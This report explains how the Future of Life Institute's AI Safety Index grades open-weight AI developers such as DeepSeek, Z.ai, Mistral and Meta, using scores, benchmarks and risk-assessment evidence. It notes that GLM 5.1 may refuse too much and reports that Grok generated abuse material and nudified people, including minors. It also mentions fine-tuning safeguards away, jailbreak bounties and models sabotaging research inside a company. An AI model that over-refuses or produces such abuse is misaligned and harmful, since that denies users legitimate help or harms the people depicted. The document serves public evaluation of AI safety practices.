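# How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades open-weight AI developers

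## What is the AI Safety Index, and how does it turn evidence into a grade?

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, publishes it about twice a year. A panel of outside experts, most of them professors, marks each company from A to F on matters such as how it tests its models for dangerous abilities, what it tells the public, and whether it has a plan for keeping future systems under control. The first edition appeared in December 2024. The fourth and latest, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies, none of which scored above a C+.

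FLI's stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on large-scale AI training, which drew 30,000 signatories, according to Time. FLI therefore campaigns on the subject its index grades. It chooses the companies, indicators and graders, but does not assign the grades itself.

When the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2024), its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said the purpose was to give the public "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand on ..." The Index has no legal force, but FLI hopes that comparison will push companies to improve. The summer edition of FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), for instance, advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their whistleblowing policies in full, as OpenAI had. A year later, only Anthropic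 of the four had done so, and nobody has shown that the Index influenced its decision.

### Open-weight and closed developers

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights." The developer of a closed model keeps that file and lets outsiders use the model only through its own or licensed services, so it can watch for misuse, block requests, patch the model or cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

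One such modification is fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further. People mostly use it to adapt a model to a task, but it can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Open weights also help researchers, who can study the model without asking permission.

Among the companies in the Index, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu AI in the first two editions) are the ones known for releasing model weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep their leading models closed. A company can release the weights of some models and withhold others, but FLI grades companies rather than individual models, and it applies the same indicators to all of them.

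### The four editions and the six domains

An indicator is a single item of evidence, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. The number of indicators, the panel and the list of companies have changed with every edition. The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's own reports: *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the summer 2025 edition, the winter edition of *AI Safety Index* (2025), and the 2026 edition.

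| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | November 27, 2024 |
| July 2025 | 7 (DeepSeek joins) | 33 | 6 | June 24, 2025 |
| December 2025 | 8 (Alibaba Cloud joins) | 35 | 8 | November 8, 2025 |
| July 2026 | 9 (Mistral joins) | 37 | 7 | June 3, 2026 |

FLI sorts the indicators into six domains, and reviewers grade the domains, not the single indicators. With one example from each, the domains of the July 2026 edition are:

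- Risk Assessment: does the company run human uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people to do harm?
- Current Harms: does it prevent users from disabling a model's safeguards through fine-tuning?
- Safety Frameworks: do its published rules for extreme risks contain measurable thresholds that trigger a response?
- Existential Safety: does it publish research on reducing extreme risks, for example on how to supervise systems more capable than people?
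- Governance & Accountability: can outsiders read its whistleblowing policy?
- Information Sharing: does it publish its system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a deployed model?

### One grade from start to finish

DeepSeek's grade of December 2025 shows the procedure well, because FLI published both the dates and the domain scores for that edition.

FLI first chose which companies to grade by taking the developers of the ten best models on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, as of October 8, 2025. DeepSeek qualified, and although Meta did not, FLI kept it for one more edition because Meta was still investing heavily. In 2026 DeepSeek needed the same exception because it had no top-ten model on the selection date, April 11, and released its V4 model only afterwards. By then FLI had also written down a rule requiring at least one company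 each from North America, Europe and Asia.

FLI's staff then searched the public record for evidence, including model cards (the documents that developers release with a model to describe its abilities, tests and limits), research papers, policies, blog posts, interviews and testimony. They added benchmark results, press reports and assessments by other research groups. On October 13 FLI also e-mailed each company a survey of 34 questions about matters that companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblowing rules, testing by outsiders and the use of new models inside the company. DeepSeek did not answer by the October 31 deadline. In the July 2026 round, five of nine companies answered the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

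FLI then arranged everything into grading sheets. For each indicator, a sheet contains a definition, a reason for including it and a table with one column per company. In the December 2025 sheet on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with serious harm, Anthropic's column is full of named tests, methods and page references. In DeepSeek's column, FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for biological and chemical risk, cyberattacks, autonomous AI research and scheming. The sheets also summarize the relevant Chinese rules and the EU's code of practice for AI developers as background, not as grading criteria.

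The panel received the sheets on November 10 and had until November 20 to grade. FLI picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and in practice they are academics and people from nonprofits. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Sneha Revanur of the youth organization Encode have sat on all four panels.

Reviewers are supposed to grade against an absolute standard, not on a curve. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the scale for Risk Assessment in 2024. An A requires a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, with outside verification. A C means a serious effort with notable limitations, a D means assessments too thin to gauge the level of risk, and an F means the company has not seriously engaged. FLI also told the 2024 panel, its first, that it would add a small bonus for the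 two smaller firms, xAI and Zhipu AI. It later dropped the idea for simplicity, and the bonus would not have changed the ranking.

Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, so one may care most about a company's own tests and another about whether outsiders checked them. FLI assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. In December 2025, it required at least three grades per domain. FLI publishes the average grade for each domain and quotes some of the reviewers' comments without naming them, but it doesn't publish individual grades.

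Because of that secrecy, a reader who sees a D on the scorecard cannot tell whether reviewers agreed on it or compromised between a C and an F. In July 2026, for example, reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no public record on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies either.

### From letters to numbers and back

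To take an average, FLI turns letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3, so a C+ is 2.3 and a D- is 0.7. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores. These are the December 2025 scores that the Future of Life Institute gave for DeepSeek and for Alibaba Cloud:

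| Domain | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.00 (D) | 1.00 (D) |
| Current Harms | 1.67 (D+) | 1.43 (D+) |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.55 (F) | 0.55 (F) |
| Existential Safety | 0.00 (F) | 0.00 (F) |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.14 (D) | 1.34 (D+) |
| Information Sharing | 1.74 (C-) | 1.54 (D+) |
| Average | 1.02 (D) | 0.98 (D-) |

DeepSeek's six scores add up to 6.10, and a sixth of that is 1.02. Alibaba's add up to 5.86, which gives 0.98. (The two zeros are a rare glimpse of individual grades. Since no grade is worth less than 0, an average of 0.00 means that every reviewer who graded the domain gave an F.)

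FLI does not explain how it converts an average back into a letter, but all the scores in this edition are consistent with rounding down. DeepSeek's 1.67 in Current Harms is much closer to a C- (1.7) than to a D+ (1.3), but it was graded D+. Likewise, Alibaba's 0.98 fell just short of a D (1.0).

A two-step change in one reviewer's grade for a single domain could have closed the gap. If one of Alibaba's domains had three reviewers, the minimum, and one of them had given it a D+ instead of a D-, the domain average would have risen by 0.2. The overall score would have risen by about 0.03 to 1.01, which is a D.

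OpenAI's overall score crossed a grade boundary in the other direction, falling from 2.31 (C+) in December 2025 to 2.28 (C) in July 2026. The scorecard and the website version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) both list the new grade as C, but the running text of the full report mistakenly lists a C+ beside the same 2.28. Numerical scores are a better starting point than letters for comparing companies or editions, but in 2026 only the overall scores can be compared this way, because FLI published the domain grades as letters alone.

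Most steps on the grading scale are worth 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from D- to F is worth 0.7. A reviewer's choice between D- and F therefore moves the average about twice as far as a choice between B and B-. F also covers a wide range of scores. In July 2026, xAI with 0.65 and Mistral with 0.33 both received an F.

All six domains count equally towards the overall grade, however many indicators they have. In July 2026, Information Sharing had ten indicators and Existential Safety had four. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each one in Existential Safety would count two and a half times as much as each one in Information Sharing.

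### The limits of the method

The Index's largest weakness is that it depends on what companies choose to disclose. In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing leaves the same blanks in the grading sheet as one that never tests. FLI surveys companies partly to fill these gaps, but the survey helps only where companies answer it.

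FLI also cannot verify what companies do disclose, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved." It can only use practices with public evidence as indicators. For example, it does not grade how well a company guards its model weights against theft, since companies rarely publish that. Safety culture is similarly hard to document from outside. The evidence for Current Harms relies on benchmarks, which FLI says probably understate the real harm. FLI also accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting reviewers decide how to weight the evidence makes consistent grading harder.

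Changes to the indicators make grades harder to compare over time, though FLI does not list this among the Index's limitations. It presents the largely stable set of indicators as a strength because it lets readers follow a company from edition to edition. The core indicators have stayed the same since July 2025, but FLI keeps changing others. For December 2025 it dropped two robustness tests that it could not repeat on newer models and added a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. It also added three indicators on voluntary commitments, one of which covers endorsement of FLI's own statement against building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, and moved lobbying from Governance & Accountability to Information Sharing. In July 2026 it added indicators on safety incidents and military use to Current Harms, so a company's grade there could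 fall without any change in its conduct.

The panel also changes. Two reviewers left and one joined between the last two editions. If all seven members of the 2026 panel had graded every domain, and one of them had consistently graded one step lower than the person they replaced, every company's overall score would have dropped by about 0.04. OpenAI lost the plus on its grade over a difference of 0.03. A change that small is not evidence that a company's safety practices got better or worse, but a change of half a point or more is much harder to attribute to the panel.

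## What grades have open-weight developers received, and does releasing weights lower them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all with closed flagships, have taken the first three places in every edition of the Index. (A flagship is a company's leading model at the time, and FLI collects most of its evidence on that model.) Companies with open flagships have always finished below these three, but so has xAI, whose flagship was closed in all four editions.

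The Future of Life Institute has published these overall grades and scores so far. "Open" marks an edition in which the company's flagship model had open weights.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
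| Meta | F (0.65), open | D (1.06), open | D (1.10), open | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62), open | D (1.12), open | D- (0.88), open |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37), open | D (1.02), open | F (0.47), open |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33), open |

Meta is the only company whose score has risen every time. It ranked last in December 2024 and fourth in July 2026, when its score was twice as high. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 during 2025 and then lost most of that gain. Z.ai's score fell, rose and fell again, and has never exceeded 1.12. Alibaba Cloud's score fell slightly between its two appearances. Mistral's 0.33 is the lowest score any company has received.

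The order of the companies below the top three sometimes means very little. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored five of them within 0.19 points of each other, from xAI at 1.17 to Alibaba Cloud at 0.98. By July 2026, the scores of the six companies below the top three spanned almost a full point.

### Whose flagship was open?

In December 2024, Meta was the only graded developer whose flagship model had public weights. The Future of Life Institute listed that model as Llama 3.1 405B. Zhipu AI had released a small version of GLM-4 but kept the flagship version closed. Google and xAI had also released smaller or older models.

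DeepSeek joined the Index in July 2025 with R1, an open model, and Meta's flagship by then was Llama 4 Maverick, also open. Zhipu's case is less clear. Reviewers criticized it, along with Meta and DeepSeek, for fully releasing its weights, but the Future of Life Institute still listed its flagship as "GLM-4," the name of the closed model from the previous edition. The table lists Zhipu as open, based on the reviewers' comments.

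In December 2025, the flagship models of Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai all had open weights. Alibaba Cloud, which was new to the index, had released the weights of many of its Qwen models but not those of the largest one.

Meta then switched to a closed model for its new flagship, Muse Spark. The July 2026 grading sheet lists the weights of Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max as "protected," and those of DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Mistral's Large 3 as fully released. So reviewers graded two of the five companies known for open weights mainly on models that outsiders can't download.

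### What the averages hide

The three companies whose flagship models are open-weight averaged 0.56 (F) in July 2026, compared with 2.32 (C+) for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These averages alone don't show whether releasing weights caused the gap.

But the comparison leaves out the other three companies with closed flagships. Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI averaged 0.95, and against them the gap is 0.39 points instead of 1.76. Z.ai, with an open flagship, scored slightly above Alibaba Cloud and well above xAI. In December 2025 there was no gap outside the top three. Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek averaged 1.08, and xAI and Alibaba Cloud had the same average, within rounding.

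An average of three companies is also fragile. Without Z.ai, the open group's average in July 2026 would have been 0.40.

### How openness enters the evidence

Weight release counts most directly in the Current Harms domain, through the indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning," though FLI has no indicator for openness itself. The indicator distinguishes hosted fine-tuning, where the developer runs the training on its own platform and its core safety filters stay on, from full weight release, where users change the weights themselves and can potentially disable every protection.

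The exception is a model with tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive further training, so an open-weight developer could in principle do well on this indicator. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to invest in research on such safeguards. A year later, it recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for the flagship models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

The indicator depends heavily on which model counts as a company's best. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 series are also free to download, but FLI records them as "non-frontier" because their developers have stronger models. The sheet lists Mistral's frontier weights as released because Mistral released its best model, and Alibaba's as protected because Alibaba released its second best.

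That is a questionable way to measure danger, because someone who wants a model that never refuses will not care whether its developer has a better one in reserve. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warns that open-weight models are rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. If that is right, a "non-frontier" release today may be more capable than the frontier releases that worried reviewers in 2024.

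Openness is also an advantage in the same domain. The user privacy indicator covers whether people can run a company's frontier model on their own hardware, which keeps their conversations from the developer. Reviewers said in July 2025 that this allows the highest level of privacy. Running models locally has become more relevant since then, because by July 2026 all nine companies trained on users' conversations by default, some with exceptions for business customers.

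However, the July 2026 privacy row appears to contain a mistake. It has a "Yes" for Meta, meaning that outsiders can host its frontier model privately, but the fine-tuning row lists the weights of that same model, Muse Spark, as protected. The fine-tuning row is more believable because it also lists Llama 4 Maverick as Meta's latest open model. The "Yes" is probably left over from an earlier edition, when Llama was the flagship. FLI seems to reuse old rows elsewhere too, since the fine-tuning links for DeepSeek's V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5 lead to the older R1 and GLM-4.6.

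Mistral's cell on private hosting appears to be empty, even though the fine-tuning row lists its flagship as fully released. On a literal reading, Meta gets credit on the sheet for both protecting its weights and sharing them, while Mistral gets credit for neither. It is unknown whether any reviewer noticed this.

In December 2024, reviewers also considered openness elsewhere in the index. Under Governance & Accountability, they said that Meta's release of advanced models had enabled misuse and undermined accountability. Under existential safety, they said that its open approach might reduce the risk of concentrated power. In the Risk Assessment sheet, the Future of Life Institute listed Llama's public weights as a form of access for outside researchers. It also noted that Meta's descriptions of its human trials did not mention removing the model's safeguards first, a step it considered critical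 for an open-weight model.

Criticism of weight release has since become rarer. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights," as part of a culture that takes extreme risks more seriously. It gave no such advice to DeepSeek or Z.ai. In July 2026 neither its recommendations to companies nor its summary of the reviewers' comments on Current Harms addressed weight release. The recommendations for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral were about governance, missing safety frameworks and, for Mistral, poor benchmark results.

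### Why refusal benchmarks miss the difference

Much of the evidence on Current Harms consists of benchmarks, and these treat open and closed models alike. AIR-Bench, from Stanford, contains 5,694 requests that a model ought to refuse, in 314 categories of risk. The score is the share that it does refuse. HELM Safety, also from Stanford, combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. On both, 1 is the best possible score. The Future of Life Institute reported these results in July 2026:

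| Company and model tested | Weights | AIR-Bench | HELM Safety | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.86 | 0.96 | B- |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.93 | 0.97 | C |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.77 | 0.87 | C |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3.6 Max | Closed | 0.86 | 0.98 | C- |
| Z.ai, GLM 5.1 | Open | 0.94 | 0.81 | C- |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Closed | No result | No result | D- |
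| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Open | 0.78 | 0.80 | D- |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | Closed | 0.77 | 0.87 | F |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Open | 0.40 | 0.67 | F |

(Gemini's 0.77 on AIR-Bench must be an error. FLI gives it between 0.81 and 0.85 in each of the four categories that make up the score, and an average can't be lower than all its parts.)

GLM 5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score in the table, 0.94, just ahead of GPT-5.5. But the test covers only the model as Z.ai released it, so the score doesn't show how a copy fine-tuned to stop refusing would behave. Users of GPT-5.5 can't make such a copy, though they can try to get around its refusals.

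Even for the unmodified model, a high refusal score on AIR-Bench can be misleading. A model should refuse every request in the benchmark, so one that refused everything would get full marks. GLM 5.1 may refuse too much, since it scored 0.46 on XSTest, a HELM test of whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. That was by far the lowest score of the eight models tested.

FLI also uses hazardous virology questions from the Center for AI Safety. It calls the result a refusal rate but counts lower numbers as better, so the figures only make sense as the share of questions that a model answered. On that reading, GLM 5.1 answered 98.4% and GPT-5.5 answered 84%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 42.3%. Keeping weights closed does not guarantee a better result, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is closed and answered 99.5%.

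Among the three open flagships, the Current Harms grades broadly follow the benchmark results. Mistral had the worst average on every benchmark in that domain, which is enough to explain its F without treating openness as an additional cause.

### Does openness itself lower a grade?

The best evidence that releasing weights lowers grades comes from the index's first edition, in December 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 did about as well as OpenAI's models on the benchmarks for Current Harms. It scored slightly lower on AIR-Bench (0.59 against 0.63) and slightly higher on TrustLLM, a broad test of trustworthiness. It was also more resistant to attacks. In one test, Llama had 10 violations and GPT-4o had 67. In another, about 2% of attacks succeeded against Llama and 4% against GPT-4o.

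Meta nevertheless received 1.18 for the domain, while OpenAI received 1.68. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers criticized Meta for publishing its weights, because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards. Other indicators may also have contributed to the gap. For example, OpenAI labeled its generated images, while Llama's outputs carried no watermark. If openness accounted for the whole half point, it lowered Meta's overall score by a sixth of that, or 0.08 points. Restoring those points would have been just enough to raise Meta's grade from F to D-, but Meta would still have come last.

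A similar calculation for July 2026 shows roughly how much the fine-tuning indicator can matter. It is one of nine indicators in Current Harms. If a reviewer weighed all nine evenly, the difference between an A and an F on this one would move the domain grade by 0.44 and the overall score by 0.07. A much more extreme assumption is that openness explains the entire gap in Current Harms between the three open developers and Anthropic. Raising all three to Anthropic's B- would add roughly 0.3 to their average overall score, and they would still be more than 1.4 points behind the leading labs.

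Most of that gap comes from domains that have little to do with releasing weights. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral each got an F in both Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability. A company that releases its weights can still publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework. Meta had a framework while its flagship model was still open, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 1.5 for Safety Frameworks, the same score as Google DeepMind and xAI.

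xAI shows that a closed flagship doesn't protect a company from failing. It got an F overall in July 2026 and another in Current Harms, where reviewers cited reports that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a mass scale and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. Being able to block such requests helps only if the developer does so. In July 2025, too, xAI's 1.5 in Current Harms was lower than the 1.65 that Meta received with open weights.

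Meta's switch to a closed flagship is the closest available test of whether releasing weights lowers grades. Its overall score rose by 0.22 between December 2025 and July 2026, but its grade for Current Harms, the domain that includes the fine-tuning indicator, fell from D+ to D-. The rise therefore doesn't clearly show that closing the weights helped. It came from other domains, after Meta published a long safety report on Muse Spark and answered FLI's survey, which it had not done for either 2025 edition. Z.ai's Current Harms grade rose from D to C- with an open flagship, while its overall score fell.

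Meta's fall in Current Harms has other plausible causes, so it doesn't show that reviewers no longer mind open weights. Safety incidents were now an indicator, and one reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues," citing a jury finding of $375 million. FLI also had no benchmark results for Muse Spark. Without these problems, closing the weights might have raised the grade.

The companies also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of releasing weights. In July 2026, two Chinese companies and a French one had open flagship models, while all the American companies had closed ones. A low score for the open group could therefore reflect local regulation, company size or disclosure habits. Openness and low grades may also share a cause, since a company that worries little about extreme risks has less reason to withhold its weights or write a safety framework.

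Nobody outside the panel can isolate how releasing weights affects grades, because each reviewer decides how much each indicator counts, and FLI publishes neither those decisions nor the individual grades. FLI could measure the effect fairly easily by asking each reviewer to grade Current Harms twice, once with the fine-tuning and private-hosting rows and once without.

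## Why did reviewers mark these developers down on risk assessment and transparency?

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, four of the five developers known for open weights, got an F in Risk Assessment in July 2026. They had published almost nothing on whether their flagship models could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. They also had no safety framework, meaning no published rules for extreme risks. Meta, the fifth, whose flagship was closed by then, had published a detailed safety report and got a D+.

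### The six risk assessment indicators

This domain covers tests that a company has run on its flagship model, not tests it has only promised. The first three indicators are about the company's own work, and the other three about outsiders.

- Dangerous capability evaluations: did the company test whether the model can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, automate AI research, or deceive people?
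- Elicitation: how hard did testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, for example by giving it tools, more time to think or many attempts?
- Human uplift trials: did the company compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model?
- Independent review: did outside experts check the company's own tests and its conclusions?
- External testing before release: did outsiders run their own tests, and were they free to publish the results?
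- Bug bounties: does the company pay people who find ways around the model's safeguards?

Elicitation matters especially for open-weight models. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to. Testers therefore often use a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse. Users of an open-weight model can make a similar version by fine-tuning it, so a developer that tests only the refusing version will underestimate the risk.

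No company did well on all six. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models and no independent review at any company. Anthropic had run uplift trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Meta had described human trials for Llama 3.1 in 2024 but reported none for its new flagship, Muse Spark.

### Risk assessment grades by edition

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
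|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D+ | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D | F |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

In July 2025, the panel told the Future of Life Institute that Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and xAI lacked basic documentation of critical risks. Model cards and dangerous capability evaluations were mostly absent. DeepSeek scored 0, Zhipu 0.35 and Meta 1.0.

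Z.ai's grade rose in December 2025 after it shared more about its process. The Future of Life Institute also praised it for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. But in the next survey, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release, which helps explain why its grade fell back to an F.

The drops in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's grades are harder to explain. DeepSeek got a D in December 2025, even though FLI had found no tests for biological, chemical or cyber risk then either. FLI's 2026 scale describes a D as "fragmented assessments" and an F as "no credible assessment," so an F better fits a developer for which FLI found no such tests. Reviewers may also have become stricter, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in this domain. So DeepSeek's F is weak evidence that its testing got worse.

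### The 2026 evidence on biological and cyber risk

The Future of Life Institute recorded these conclusions for each flagship model. Each company defines its own risk levels, so "high" at Meta and "High" at OpenAI don't mean the same thing.

| Company and model | Biological and chemical risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate |
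| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details of tests | 43.2% on CyberGym, reported as an ability |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Mistral, Large 3 | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs strong safeguards, but below the threshold for novel weapons | Roughly similar to Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
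| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Reached the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Test results, but no risk level | Test results, but no risk level |

Z.ai presented as an achievement its model's 43.2% score on CyberGym, a public benchmark of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. It published no score at which it would add safeguards or keep the weights private, so FLI noted that the figure was unrelated to risk assessment. Anthropic also ran CyberGym on Opus 4.7, but it compared the result with those of its other models and used it to judge how much the new model added to cyber risk.

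### Meta's safety report beside OpenAI's system card

Meta tested Muse Spark's scientific knowledge and its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work and carry out scientific tasks with software tools. It tested both the normal model and a helpful-only version. It ran the most sensitive tests on isolated computers without external tools, so it treated those results as a lower bound on the model's abilities.

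Meta could not rule out that the model could contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack if released without safeguards. It lowered the risk rating to "moderate or lower" for the model with safeguards, a level its framework treats as acceptable for release.

That lower rating probably depends on keeping the weights private. Meta's framework requires safeguards to withstand realistic attacks for the planned type of release, which for open weights include fine-tuning the safeguards away. Meta's own rules would therefore have made an open release of Muse Spark difficult to justify, though that may not be why Meta closed its flagship.

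To test cyber risk, Meta gave Muse Spark a computer with standard hacking tools and up to 30 attempts at some challenges. Meta judged that the model did not materially change the threat from network break-ins, large-scale exploitation of critical vulnerabilities, or fraud.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a similar structure. Its biology tests include 350 unpublished questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and a set of laboratory problems that OpenAI also gave to 12 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI concluded that the model was highly capable but below its Critical level. It reached the same conclusion for cybersecurity because GPT-5.5 could not independently produce complete, working attacks on well-defended real software.

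OpenAI's main advantage is outside scrutiny. Government institutes in the US and the UK tested GPT-5.5, and neither has financial ties to the company. Meta named eight outside testers, including SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But Meta did not specify its financial ties to them or how free they were to publish.

OpenAI also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the model's refusals on all five of OpenAI's biology questions. According to the detailed entry in FLI's grading sheet, Meta's bounty program covers only privacy and security flaws, such as ways to extract training data. Elsewhere in the report, FLI praises Meta because its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors." The two statements conflict, and the detailed entry is probably right because it describes the program's scope and links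 to its rules.

Meta did better than OpenAI on timing because its outside testers finished before broad internal use of the model began, whereas OpenAI's finished afterward. This matters because a model can also cause harm inside a company, for example by sabotaging research.

Reviewers also seem to have treated missing manipulation tests unevenly. They faulted Meta for leaving these tests out, but FLI found none for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 either, and two reviewers called OpenAI's coverage the broadest.

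Meta's D+ looks harsh beside OpenAI's C+. FLI's description of a D includes weak elicitation and no external review, but Meta had used helpful-only models and outside testers. If "external review" means an independent check of the company's own tests, OpenAI had none either. Reviewers may have doubted the quality of Meta's tests, but the comments FLI published don't explain the full-letter gap.

### What reviewers found lacking in the closed labs

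The leading labs' grades were far from good, and some of the criticism applied to the whole industry. In July 2026 one reviewer objected to an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and said companies didn't discuss how they chose which risks to test. Another criticism was "safety-washing," in which companies market a model as safer than its rivals even though they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

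Reviewers also often complained about the lack of independent audits. They said that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" and that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. Some outside testers accept payment from the developer, and developers often control what testers can publish about their work before release. OpenAI says its payments never depend on the results.

A year earlier, a reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that companies rarely explained how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. She had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time." She still gave Anthropic the highest score of any company, so even the best grade in this domain did not mean she trusted the company's tests to prevent harm.

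### Why downloadable weights don't count as documentation

Outside researchers who download GLM-5 may find dangers that Z.ai missed, but by then it is too late to withdraw the model, so what the company tested before release still matters.

Outsiders also can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran, how it wants the model to behave or whether it would report a serious incident. The weights don't include the system prompt. People who run a copy of the model write their own prompt, and the developer can keep its chatbot's prompt secret.

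Information Sharing covers these matters, along with voluntary commitments, public statements about extreme risks and positions on regulation. The developers received these grades:

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | F | D | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | C | D | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | – | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D+ | D |
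| Mistral | – | – | – | D- |

Meta came last in December 2024 largely because reviewers criticized it for lobbying against safety regulation and for having leaders who dismissed extreme risks. They credited the other companies, including Zhipu, with publicly acknowledging those risks. Zhipu's C was therefore not strong evidence that it documented its models well, and Meta got an F even though it released its model weights openly.

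By July 2026 the two had traded places, though only one grade step separated them. The Future of Life Institute recorded this evidence on them and the other developers, with Anthropic as a comparison:

| Evidence | Meta | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes system prompts | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Publishes a behavior specification | Promised | No | No | No | No | Yes |
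| Reported to the G7 on its safety practices | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Signed the EU code of practice | Declined | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | Yes | Yes |
| Signed the 2024 Seoul safety commitments | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answered FLI's 2026 survey | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

A behavior specification describes what a developer wants its model to do, including when instructions conflict. OpenAI's is about 28,000 words long. Meta has promised to publish one that covers honesty, refusals and whether the model accepts being shut down, and then to report how well its models follow it. Anthropic's published system prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

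Meta has promised to update its safety report if a model is involved in a major incident. It has also agreed with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to share information about serious threats. FLI listed only legal duties to report unlawful content and misuse for the three Chinese companies, and found nothing for Mistral. OpenAI is also weak on incident reporting. It regularly publishes reports on misuse it has stopped, but told FLI it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

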